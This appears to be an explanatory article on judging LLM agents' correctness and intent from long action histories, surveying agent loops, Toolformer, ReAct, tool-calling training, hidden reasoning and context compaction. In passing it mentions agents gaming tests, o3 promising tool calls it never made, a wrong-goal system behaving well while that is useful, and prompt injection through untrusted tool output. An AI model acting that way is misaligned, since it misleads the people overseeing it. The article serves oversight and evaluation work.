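# Judging the intent and correctness of LLM agents from long action histories

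## Action histories and what readers try to judge from them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. An LLM agent is a language model that can also use tools, for example to search a database, edit a file or make a payment. It reads the result of each action and then acts again, sometimes thousands of times, toward a goal that a person has set. People who rely on agents usually see only a final message that the work is finished. To find out whether the agent did the work properly, or what it was trying to do, they have to read the saved history of its actions.

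That history can be very long. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper on software for reading such histories, examines a run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The main agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 other agents. The run came to almost 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words), 89 percent of which came from work the main agent had delegated.

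### The parts of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something outside the model, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the response is a tool call, the program runs it, adds the output, called an observation, to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message.

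The program around the model is called the harness. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools together with the code that connects them to the model.) In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness. The model has no memory of its own, so the harness has a lot to do. The textbook treats the model as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a, and nothing in the model changes between calls. At step 200 the agent is the same model as at step 1, reading a longer text. If a fact from step 12 has dropped out of that text, the model no longer has it.

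Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. When a run's history no longer fits, the harness has to shorten it, often by compaction, which replaces earlier parts with a summary.

An agent can also start sub-agents to do part of the task, each with its own instructions and history. Pilditch and colleagues therefore distinguish between the model (the fixed network weights), the agent (the model with tools in an environment), and the system (everything around the agent, including monitors and any multi-agent harness). A good or bad run is evidence about the whole combination, and working out how much of the result is due to the model takes further work.

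A chain of thought is the reasoning text that many models write before they answer or act. An LLM judge is a language model that assesses another model's work, usually because there is too much of it for people to read. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says such judges can handle open-ended tasks at scale, but warns that their verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against human graders. Agreement among several judges is a sign of consistency, as Pilditch and colleagues point out, but only a comparison with some ground truth, usually an expert's validated judgment, can establish that they are right.

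### The agent loop in symbols

Researchers usually model an agent's run as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent acts in a world whose full state it cannot see. The notation below largely follows *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026).

Let g be the goal, written in ordinary language. At step t the environment is in some state sₜ, for instance the complete contents of a company's databases. The agent receives only an observation oₜ, a partial view of that state. Its history so far is

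hₜ = (g, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

and it draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on this history:

aₜ ∼ π(· | hₜ)

Here π is the policy, the rule that turns histories into actions. In an LLM agent the model's parameters play this role, as Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, explain. The sign ∼ means "sampled from", so the same history can lead to different actions on different occasions. The action moves the environment to a new state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the environment returns the observation oₜ₊₁, and the history grows to

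hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

Many agents write some reasoning before each action. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) gives that reasoning its own symbol, yₜ: the model first samples yₜ, and then samples the action aₜ with yₜ already in view. A step is then the triple (yₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁), and a run of n steps forms the trajectory

τ = (g, o₁, y₁, a₁, o₂, y₂, a₂, …, oₙ, yₙ, aₙ, oₙ₊₁)

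where the last observation may be empty, because a final message to the user often brings nothing back.

The agent acts on its history hₜ, but whether the action was good depends on the state of the world, sₜ. An action can therefore be wrong even if it was sensible given everything the agent had read, and a careless action can turn out fine.

The person who later reads the record often sees less than the agent did. A trajectory is the sequence of steps as it happened, and a transcript is the saved record of it. Many writers use the words interchangeably, and Anthropic defines a transcript as the complete record of an attempt, "also called a trace or trajectory". But the two can differ. In the sample log that Bolin prints, the entry for the model's reasoning holds a short readable summary and an encrypted string that OpenAI's server can decrypt. The reasoning yₜ was part of the trajectory,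 but a reader of that log can read only the summary.

### Result, process and intent

Readers bring three different questions to a transcript:

- Result: did the run end with what the task required?
- Process: was each step right?
- Intent: what was the agent trying to do?

The result of an agent's work is the state of the environment, and the agent's closing message is only a claim about that state. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Whether the agent succeeded also depends on the standard used to judge it. The same guide describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written but got the customer a better solution.

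Judging an agent's process raises more questions than judging its result, because there are more things to check. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an ordinary predictive model, where one input leads to one output and there is one decision to explain, with an agent, whose success or failure depends on a whole sequence of decisions. In the paper's tests on two agent benchmarks, an LLM judge marked violations in each run without seeing whether the run had succeeded. Inconsistent tracking of the task's state was 2.7 times as prevalent in failed runs as in successful ones, and was associated with a 49 percent lower probability of success. Bad steps and bad results therefore tend to occur together, but they are separate findings, and a final score leaves out abandoned strategies, recoveries and attempts to game the test.

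Intent is harder to define, let alone to check. One workable definition is that an agent's intent is the goal that best predicts what the agent would do if circumstances changed. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) applies it to language models, holding that a system has a belief or other mental state to the extent that attributing it lets an observer predict the system's behavior. The paper shows why changed circumstances matter with the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One afternoon's whining is consistent with both explanations, so it is more useful to observe what the dog does when the owner is clearly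 skeptical. If it keeps whining anyway, habit is the more likely explanation.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the same idea into a number. Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, at even odds, which runs toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The hypothesis that the mouse is after the cheese, with an allowance for imperfect skill, predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50. A coin flip manages −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese, and a mouse that never missed would score 0.69. The measure therefore comes in degrees, and it can credit a goal to an agent that often fails. (It has one odd feature: a mouse that always fled from the cheese would also score 0.69.)

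Changing an agent's circumstances can separate two goals that would explain the same behavior. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a small grid toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent picked up the key in every run, which is equally consistent with a goal of reaching the square and a goal of collecting keys. When the door was removed but the key remained, the agent picked up the key in 17 percent of runs and reached the square in 98.9 percent. The goal of reaching the square clearly predicts the agent's behavior better, though not perfectly, since 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward the useless key.

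This definition applies to a mouse, a chess program or a language model, whether or not any of them is conscious. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) similarly says that attributing intent to an AI system implies nothing about theory of mind or moral status. Some philosophers think prediction is not enough and that a real belief also needs an internal structure that represents it. Smith and colleagues prefer the predictive view partly because it requires less.

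Under this definition, several goals may predict the same behavior in every situation anyone cares about, and then there may be no fact about which one the agent "really" has. Observers can usually assume an animal's drives (food, safety, mating) and work out its beliefs from its actions, but Smith and colleagues note that both are uncertain for language models. Arghal and colleagues warn that an agent that consistently fails may have a goal but be unable to reach it, and that a system with the wrong goal may behave well for as long as good behavior is useful to it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well an observer can predict an agent in new environments from its behavior alone, even assuming that a model of the world guides that behavior. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a stricter, formal definition of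 intention, which assumes that the system uses a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way, but it is unclear how far language models do so.

The phrase "if circumstances changed" is hard to apply when reading a transcript, because a transcript records only what happened in the actual circumstances.

### An invented example: quarterly revenue

Suppose a manager asks an agent for the company's net revenue (sales minus refunds) in the third quarter of 2026. The run takes five steps.

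| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the finance folder for third-quarter revenue | A sales table, a refunds table, and a draft slide giving net revenue as 12.0 million |
| 2 | Add up sales for July to September 2026 | 12.0 million |
| 3 | Add up refunds for July to September 2025 | 0 |
| 4 | Subtract refunds from sales | 12.0 million |
| 5 | Report that net revenue was 12.0 million | None; the run ends |

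Step 3 uses the wrong year, but the total is right because the company happened to pay no refunds in the third quarter of 2026 either. This is a silent fault, an error in a step that leaves the required end result intact.

To judge the result, a reader compares the figure from step 5 with the company's books. Someone has to run the correct query to do this, because the agent never looked up the 2026 refunds and the transcript doesn't contain the number that would confirm the total.

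The action column shows the error in the agent's process. The query at step 3 specifies 2025, but the task specifies 2026. Nothing else reveals the mistake, because zero is an ordinary answer and the arithmetic in step 4 is correct given its inputs. If the agent's written reasoning at step 3 had been "now subtract refunds for the quarter", a reader who skimmed the reasoning and skipped the query would have thought the step was correct.

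The table gives almost no evidence of the agent's intent. The agent may have been trying to report the true figure and made a mistake, or it may have been trying to copy the number on the draft slide or to finish quickly with any plausible number. All three goals fit all five steps, and would lead to different actions only if the conditions changed. If the slide had read 13.0 million, an agent aiming at the truth should still report 12.0, while one copying the slide should report 13.0. If the database had returned a warning at step 3 that it held no refund data for 2025, an agent aiming at the truth should correct the year, while one trying to finish quickly should continue without correcting it.

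Some changes would be useless for judging the agent's goal. If the 2026 table contained half a million in refunds, an agent that repeated the error at step 3 would report 12.0 million whatever its goal, so the wrong answer would be evidence of little besides the error.

### Two layers of opacity

The transcript doesn't show why the agent wrote 2025, because the cause lies inside a single model call. According to *Represented but Not Used* (2026), the model first forms a hidden representation of the history at each of its layers, as large arrays of numbers. These representations produce the probabilities of the available actions, and an action appears as text only after that. An old date somewhere in the prompt may have made 2025 more likely, or a habit from training may have, and the output would look the same in both cases.

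Errors can also travel along the chain of calls. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, describe how a misreading at step t can narrow the reasoning at t+2, affect the choice of tool at t+4 and show up as a failure at t+7. In the revenue example, the error is two steps before the final report, and a careful reader can trace it in a minute. When a history has hundreds of steps and sub-agents have histories of their own, the same search can take days.

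The layers are opaque for different reasons. The model keeps nothing between calls, so anything step 3 contributed to step 5 must have passed through the history or a change in the environment. A reader with a complete record could in principle trace it, but records are long and have gaps. The computation inside a call, by contrast, is never written out as text. Researchers have methods for examining it, but *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most of their successes come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

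Zhu and colleagues argue that an explanation of one call can account for one action without explaining why the run as a whole failed. Even a complete account of how the model came to write 2025 would not explain why the agent didn't go back and fix the faulty query after either of the two calls that followed, even though the query was in both prompts.

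## How language models were taught to use tools

In the revenue example, a model wrote the faulty query as text and a harness ran it. A language model on its own can only write. It has no clock, calculator or way to look anything up, so researchers had to get models to write requests that other software could recognize and carry out. Their methods have changed several times since 2022, and each change affected how long the record of an agent's actions is and how much of the agent's reasoning a reader can find in it.

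*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides this history into three overlapping periods. From 2022, researchers mostly prompted existing models to use tools. From 2023, they trained models on examples of tool use, and from 2024 they increasingly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its attempts succeed. Among earlier systems, WebGPT browsed the web to collect evidence for long answers, and LaMDA used a calculator and a translator in conversation.

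### Toolformer: keeping the calls that help

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted a model to learn when a tool would be useful without people labeling thousands of examples. They used GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. Their method has four stages.

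1. Sampling. The model reads an ordinary web text, together with a prompt that contains a few examples of calls to one tool. At each position in the text, the researchers compute the probability that the model would begin a call there. They keep the likeliest positions above a threshold and have the model write several candidate calls at each.
2. Executing. Software runs every candidate call and returns the result as text.
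3. Filtering. The researchers discard calls whose results do not make the following words easier to predict.
4. Fine-tuning. They insert the surviving calls and results into the original texts, and train the model further on them.

The filter relies on the model's prediction loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that actually came next. For a call at position i, with some extra text z placed in front of the passage, the loss is

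Lᵢ(z) = − Σⱼ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens xⱼ from position i onward. The weights w fall from 1/3 for the first token to 1/15 for the fifth and are zero after that, so a call earns credit only if it helps right away. The filter compares two quantities:

- L₊ is the loss when z contains the call and its result.
- L₋ is the smaller of two losses: the loss with no call at all, and the loss with the call but no result.

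It keeps the call if L₋ − L₊ is at least a chosen threshold. The comparison includes a version without a result because the wording of a question alone can help predict the next words, and the filter should count only the improvement that comes from the tool's result.

An invented example is the sentence "The warehouse shipped 1,248 boxes in 26 days, or 48 a day", with a candidate calculator call just before "48". We treat "48" as a single token and assume that the four tokens after it contribute 0.30 to the loss in every case.

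| Text placed in front | Probability of "48" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 1.60 |
| The call without its result | 0.03 | 1.47 |
| The call and its result | 0.90 | 0.34 |

Here L₋ is 1.47 and L₊ is 0.34. The difference is 1.13, so the call passes a threshold of 1.0 but not one of 2.0. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 reduced the number of calculator examples Schick and colleagues got from 3,680 to 138.

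Calls with high scores were usually relevant, but not always. In one example from Schick and colleagues, the model inserted a search for "Fast train success" into an advertising headline. The search returned the chart history of a rock band's single, which was unrelated to the text. The call still scored 0.92 because the result happened to make the next words more predictable.

The trained model scored 40.4 percent on ASDiv, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems, while GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size, scored 14.0 percent. GPT-3 did better on general-knowledge questions, scoring 65.9 percent on TriviaQA against the trained model's 48.8.

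When the finished model writes a call, the software pauses the model, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue. The record of the warehouse sentence would read "or [Calculator(1248 / 26) → 48] 48 a day". A reader can check the inputs and the arithmetic, but the record gives no reason for the call. Training never required one, because the filter scored only how well the model predicted the text that followed.

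Part of the reason for a tool call lay outside the model. In their main tests, the researchers started a call whenever the marker that opens one was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, even if it wasn't the most likely. On a set of web questions, this raised the share of questions with a call from 8.5 percent to 100 percent. A reader could not tell from the text of a call whether the model strongly favored it or the looser rule had triggered it.

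Toolformer's records were also very short, because the researchers allowed at most one call per input. They sampled every training call independently, so the model had never seen one tool's output feed another. It could not look up today's date and then find out who held some office on that date.

### ReAct: adding thoughts to the actions

Four months before Toolformer, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had already dealt with both the missing chains of tool calls and the missing reasons for them in *ReAct*. In their main experiments, they gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model, a prompt with a few worked examples and let it continue in the same style, without further training.

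An agent normally picks each action from a set A that its environment accepts, such as searching or clicking. ReAct enlarges this set to

Â = A ∪ L

where L is the set of everything the model can write in ordinary language. An action from L is a thought. It changes nothing in the environment and brings back no observation, but it joins the history, cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), and the model reads it before choosing what to do next. Thoughts are the reasoning yₜ of the earlier notation, treated as one more kind of action.

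For questions about Wikipedia, the agent could search for a page and get its first five sentences, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer. The condensed trace below answers a question about the elevation of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. The researchers wrote the full version by hand as one of the six examples in the prompt.

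| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the area first, then its elevation | Search "Colorado orogeny" | An episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
| Nothing here about the eastern sector | Look up "eastern sector" | It extends into the High Plains |
| Now find the elevation of the High Plains | Search "High Plains" | The name refers to two different regions |
| The one in the United States is needed | Search "High Plains (United States)" | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
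| That range is the answer | Finish with "1,800 to 7,000 ft" | None |

Deleting the left column leaves the comparison method, Act, which has the same actions but no thoughts. The researchers tested both methods on four benchmarks. The figures are percentages of tasks done correctly, and those for ALFWorld come from the best of six prompts.

| Benchmark | Task | Act | ReAct | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
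| HotpotQA | Questions that need several Wikipedia passages | 25.7 | 27.4 | 29.4 (chain of thought alone) |
| FEVER | Claims to check against Wikipedia | 58.9 | 60.9 | 56.3 (chain of thought alone) |
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a text game | 45 | 71 | 37 (an agent trained on expert runs) |
| WebShop | Buying a product that fits a request | 30.1 | 40.0 | 29.1 (an agent trained on human runs) |

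Thoughts helped most in the game and the shop, where the agent had to keep track of a goal over many actions. ReAct averaged only 57 percent over the six ALFWorld prompts, but even its worst prompt (48 percent) beat the best prompt without thoughts. On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than chain of thought without tools. The best HotpotQA result, 35.1 percent, came from running ReAct first and, if it found no answer in time, taking a majority vote among chains of thought.

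Yao and colleagues compared the two methods by sampling 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA runs from each and labeling all 200 by hand.

| Label | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Among correct answers** | | |
| Sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| **Among incorrect answers** | | |
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
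| Invented reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer that did not match the official one exactly | 29% | 28% |

The second row is an early count of something close to silent faults. The difference is small in absolute terms, three runs against seven. The difference in invented facts among the failures is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. In a failure characteristic of ReAct, the model repeated the same thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop. For both methods, more than a quarter of the "failures" were correct answers that didn't match the official wording, so the scores were unreliable even for simple questions with an official answer.

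Yao and colleagues also claimed that thoughts make agents easier to understand and correct. They argued that a person could tell which information came from the model and which from the environment, and could read the thoughts to find "the decision basis of model actions". The hand labels support part of this, since the researchers could sort short runs by type of error. Their evidence on correction was a single ALFWorld run, which failed after the model wrote something false in a thought. When a person deleted the false sentence and added hints to a later thought, the agent completed the task.

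This example shows that the agent's later actions depended on the text of its thoughts, but it doesn't separate the effect of removing the mistake from the effect of adding the hints. The researchers left a systematic study for later. They also didn't compare people who read the thoughts with people who read only the actions, a comparison needed to test the claim about understanding.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later questioned whether the thoughts were responsible for ReAct's success. It attributed the gains in ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, rather than to the alternation of thoughts and actions or the specific content of the thoughts. Even swapping in synonyms could disrupt the method. However, in one of Yao and colleagues' own tests, restricting the thoughts to the current goal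 and subgoal lowered the best success rate from 71 to 53 percent, which suggests that the content of the thoughts does matter.

The dispute matters for reading transcripts because if an agent would have done as well with different thoughts, a sensible thought before an action is weak evidence of why the agent took it. Chaduvula and colleagues similarly argue that ReAct-style traces in general are the agent's own reports and can differ from the real causes of its behavior.

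These runs were short enough to read quickly. The researchers stopped the agent after seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER because more steps did not improve the results. Fewer than 1 percent of the correct HotpotQA runs used all seven steps.

### Tool calls as a built-in format

Prompting was slow, used many tokens and often failed on complex tasks, as Hu and colleagues describe, so developers began training tool use into the model. ReAct had already fine-tuned smaller PaLM models on 3,000 runs. These were selected by whether the final answer was correct, so a run that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning could be used for training. Later projects were much larger. ToolLLM covered thousands of real software interfaces, and ToolAlpaca used examples written by stronger models.

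In June 2023, tool calling became a standard product feature. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to detect when a request needed a function and to reply with the function's arguments in JSON, a text format with named fields. The developer's program served as the harness. In *OpenAI*, a blog post on the release, the programmer Simon Willison called this "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern".

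The new format made calls easier for a reader to check. In the revenue example, the start and end dates of the refund query would be in separate fields, so a simple program could flag a year that didn't match the task. But the format had fields only for a function and its arguments, not for a thought, so it didn't help a reader see why the model made a call.

Such a log also has no entry for a call the agent should have made but didn't. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, point out that logs become available only after the model has acted. If an agent skips a necessary check, the log can't show whether the model recognized the need for it.

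OpenAI warned in its announcement that untrusted text in a tool's output can contain instructions for the model to do things the user never asked for. The reason for a strange tool call may therefore be in a web page the agent read ten steps earlier, and a reader who checks only the agent's own words will miss it.

### Models trained to reason between calls

Training on examples teaches a model to imitate runs that somebody has already collected. It gives the model little practice at exploring or at recovering from its own mistakes, which is why, on Hu and colleagues' account, researchers turned to reinforcement learning. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, give a general form of the objective, which in simplified notation is to maximize the average of

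R(τ) − λ · Cost(τ)

R(τ) is the reward for how well the run τ did the task. The cost can include the number of calls, the time taken, fees or risk, and λ sets how much it counts. Neither term rewards reasoning that another person can follow, unless the designers build that into R. A reward for the whole run also doesn't identify which steps deserved it. Hu and colleagues list this problem, called credit assignment, as unsolved for long chains of calls. A person reading the transcript of a failed run faces much the same problem.

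OpenAI used this kind of training for two models it released in April 2025. *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* describes using reinforcement learning to teach the models how to use tools and to reason about when to use them. The models can search the web, run Python code or crop an image partway through a chain of thought, then continue reasoning with the result.

This made ReAct's prompting technique unnecessary for such models. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* tells developers not to ask for extra planning before each call, because the models already reason internally and asking for more may hurt performance. It also recommends passing the reasoning back to the model between calls, which developers can do in encrypted form, as in the Codex log.

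The agent thus had more reasoning to work with, while outside readers could see less of it. ReAct's thoughts were plain text in the prompt. With o3, even the short summary that stands in for the encrypted reasoning is missing before some calls, because the summarizing system needs a minimum amount of reasoning to work on. A call that follows a brief thought can appear in the record with no explanation, as it would have in Toolformer's. (People who run an open model on their own machines can save everything it writes, so this loss comes from how a company offers its model and not from reinforcement learning as such.)

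An agent's statements about what it will do also need checking. OpenAI warns in the same guide that o3 sometimes promised to call a tool in the background, or in a later turn, without doing so, so a reader who finds such a promise has to look for the call itself.

### From seven steps to a thousand

The number of steps grew quickly once developers trained models on long tasks. *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the published description of an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, reports stable tool use over 200 to 300 calls in a row. Moonshot trained the model end to end to alternate reasoning with tool calls. The company's announcement on the Kimi website describes the cycle as thinking, searching, using a browser, thinking again and writing code, so one stretch of reasoning may have to account for several actions.

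Ordinary coding runs are shorter than that, but still far longer than ReAct's. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the median run on SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems, took 39 to 42 turns with a 30-billion-parameter model and 70 to 74 with a 550-billion-parameter model. How the context was managed made almost no difference to these lengths when the context window was large. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), the median run was 36,000 tokens long, more than double the extended 16,000-token window (about 20 pages of text) that OpenAI advertised in 2023.

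Some runs are much longer. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark in which a user keeps giving feedback during a coding session, one run took the agent more than 1,000 steps. The user sent 27 messages and made 332 tool calls to inspect the work. Companies also leave agents running for hours. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer story and not a neutral source, describes the Japanese company Rakuten building agents overnight with Claude Fable 5.

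Longer runs do not contain proportionally more new information. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which Bouzenia and Pradel analyzed 120 coding runs and found the same sequences of actions recurring within a single run. AgentDiet removes redundant and outdated material from what the agent reads, which cuts input tokens by roughly 40 to 60 percent with comparable performance. A person judging the run may still want the removed text, because an agent that reads the same file six times has probably lost track of something.

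Action histories have also become less linear. A ReAct trace is a single sequence of steps that a person can read from top to bottom. Xu and colleagues argue that this format suits simple lookups but not tasks with parallel or nested parts, and that it lets early mistakes accumulate. Many newer systems plan with graphs, run independent calls at the same time, or hand parts of the task to sub-agents. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026), agents that could delegate made 68.8 percent of their tool calls inside sub-agents, at about ten calls per delegation, and each delegation is a single call in the main agent's history.

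Xu and colleagues also observe that raw histories become too large and noisy to stay useful over a long run, so practical systems compress them, reorganize them or move them to outside storage. For o3, OpenAI's guide recommends replacing old tool calls and outputs that no longer matter with a short summary. The developer or model writing the summary has to decide what matters before anyone knows how the run will end. In the revenue example, "refunds for the quarter: 0" would be a reasonable summary of step 3, but it would remove the only sign that the agent had searched the wrong year.

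## What the record leaves out

Summarizing is only one way that an agent's record can lose information. Transcripts also often lack what a reader would need to explain a single step fully. The reader would need the environment state sₜ, which *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) distinguishes from the process state pₜ, the running software's own state, including its open files and its position in a stream of random numbers. The reader would also need the context zₜ, which is the text the model actually received at that step, and the reasoning yₜ that the model wrote before acting. The context is the same as the full history hₜ only if the harness has not shortened anything.

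### State that no message reports

A tool's reply can leave it unclear what happened in the environment. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for general-purpose agents, builds this problem into its tasks. In the notation used so far, its environment changes according to

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ, w)

where w is a hidden setting that decides whether a particular operation took effect. In a travel task, for instance, an agent may request a booking and get an unclear reply, and then its transcript doesn't show whether the booking exists. The test environment stores the bookings and logs every change to them, so the researchers can check. A company whose agent books through another firm's website often can't.

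*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends the same payment instruction twice. The transcript shows two requests and two responses, but the payment tool may have run twice, or it may have run once and left two records. Restarts make this worse, because a transcript that the software rebuilds afterward may omit the first call or show it without a response. To find out what happened, someone has to check the account or the payment system's own log.

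A language model can help find gaps in the record but can't fill them. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), a model reads a finished trajectory and suggests where a company's systems may have changed without the change appearing in any observation. The prompt tells the model to treat its answer as an unverified hypothesis, so a person or program still has to check the real system.

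Process state is easy to overlook because it is unrelated to the task. For example, some test environments make tools fail at random, and the position in the random number stream determines which calls fail. The transcript shows the failures but not the position, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that runs restored without it could diverge from the original.

### Mistakes inherited from earlier runs

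A transcript usually begins with the user's request, but the files or databases the agent works on may already contain mistakes from earlier runs. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) measured how much such mistakes affect coding agents. They arranged 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, nearly all of them three bugs long. Within each chain, the correct fixes change some of the same files, functions or classes. Seven models worked through the chains, each with three ways of managing its context.

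In the clean condition, the researchers reset the project before each bug and applied the correct fixes for all the earlier ones. In the inherited condition, the agent started a new conversation for each bug but worked on the code left by its own earlier attempts. Agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs in the clean condition and 36.5 percent in the inherited one, and all 21 combinations of model and context method did worse with inherited code. The results for two of the models, given as percentages of bugs fixed, show where the difference arose.

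| Model and condition | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, clean | 61.2 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.5, inherited | 62.5 | 40.5 | 28.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, clean | 44.3 | 48.8 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, inherited | 44.7 | 24.7 | 15.1 |

Both conditions start from the same code at the first bug, and their success rates on it are almost equal. Agents with clean code did better on the later bugs, so those bugs were not harder in themselves.

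In one chain, the correct fix for an early bug changed four files, but the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. A later bug involved two of those three, and all eight of its tests failed. Early fixes that did too little were more common. In another chain, the correct fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. A test for a later bug then failed, even though the agent had correctly changed the file that bug was about. The transcript of that later session alone would show a correct edit followed by a failed test, but not the cause, which was in the code before the session began.

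With the simplest context method, agents failed 663 times on second and third bugs. In 318 of these cases (48 percent), the same model had fixed the same bug in the clean condition. Jin and colleagues attribute all 318 failures to the inherited code, but some may be due to chance, since an agent can succeed once and fail the next time from the same starting point. Some bad starting states were also not the agents' fault, because some later tests depend on requirements missing from the earlier bug reports.

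The researchers also let the agent keep its conversation from the earlier bugs, but this raised average success only from 36.5 to 36.9 percent. GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2 to 46.8 percent, while the other six models did not benefit. A long record of messages was therefore a poor substitute for code in good condition, even for the agent that wrote the messages.

### Shortened outputs and hidden reasoning

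A tool can return far more text than a model can usefully read, so a harness may cut the output before passing it to the model. The logging software may also cut the copy it saves. A reviewer reading the log may therefore think the model saw text that the harness had removed, or that it never saw text that is missing only from the log.

Suppose the refund query in the revenue example returned 900 rows, and row 700 contained a note that the 2026 refunds were in another table. If the model received only the first 200 rows but the log kept all 900, a reader would conclude that the agent had ignored the note. If the model received all 900 but the log kept only the first 200, a reader would see the agent open another table for no apparent reason. The log has to show both what the tool returned and which part of it the model received.

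Hidden reasoning differs from other omissions because the person keeping the log often can't save it. With Codex and o3, for example, customers can save only what OpenAI's servers return.

### What compaction removes

Compaction can also mislead a reader. A log that keeps only the summary loses the original evidence. If the log instead keeps the full history but not the summary, a reader may assume the agent still knew something it could no longer see. Harnesses such as the open-source OpenClaw may archive the older history in a file, so both versions sometimes exist.

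*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how summarizing an agent's context changes what the agent does next. It uses AppWorld, a set of simulated applications that an agent operates through structured requests. The applications keep their data, so an agent can look up most of what it has forgotten. The model MiniMax-M3 acted as the agent and wrote the summaries, in a harness based on OpenClaw's.

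Their main experiment looked at 590 compactions and had four stages.

1. The researchers restored the simulated applications to their state at the moment of the compaction.
2. They continued the run with the context from just before the compaction, and separately with the new summary plus the latest turn in its original wording.
3. They repeated each version five times for the first compaction in a run and three times for later ones, and stopped every continuation after at most five actions. This produced 4,640 continuations.
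4. They counted the actions that the applications rejected with an error and the calls that repeated an earlier one.

At the first action after the compaction, the version with the new summary produced 0.108 more rejected actions on average, or about one extra for every nine continuations. Rejected actions remained more frequent through all five actions. Repeated calls increased by only 0.031 at the first action, but by more from the second on, as agents tried to recover the information they had lost.

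The version without the new summary was a full history only for the first compaction in a run. For later compactions, it consisted of the previous summary followed by the steps since then. The experiment therefore measures the effect of one more compaction, and the total effect of all the compactions in a run could be larger.

A separate test did use the full history for comparison. At each decision point, the researchers sampled 24 possible next actions under each of several contexts, without carrying them out. They then measured how much the mix of actions under each context differed from the mix under the full history. The measure, total variation distance, is 0 if the model chooses each action as often under one context as under the other, and 1 if the two contexts have no chosen actions in common.

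| Context | Distance from full history |
|---|---|
| Previous summary, then the recent steps in full | 0.149 |
| Updated summary that covers the recent steps | 0.233 |
| Previous summary only, with the recent steps left out | 0.289 |

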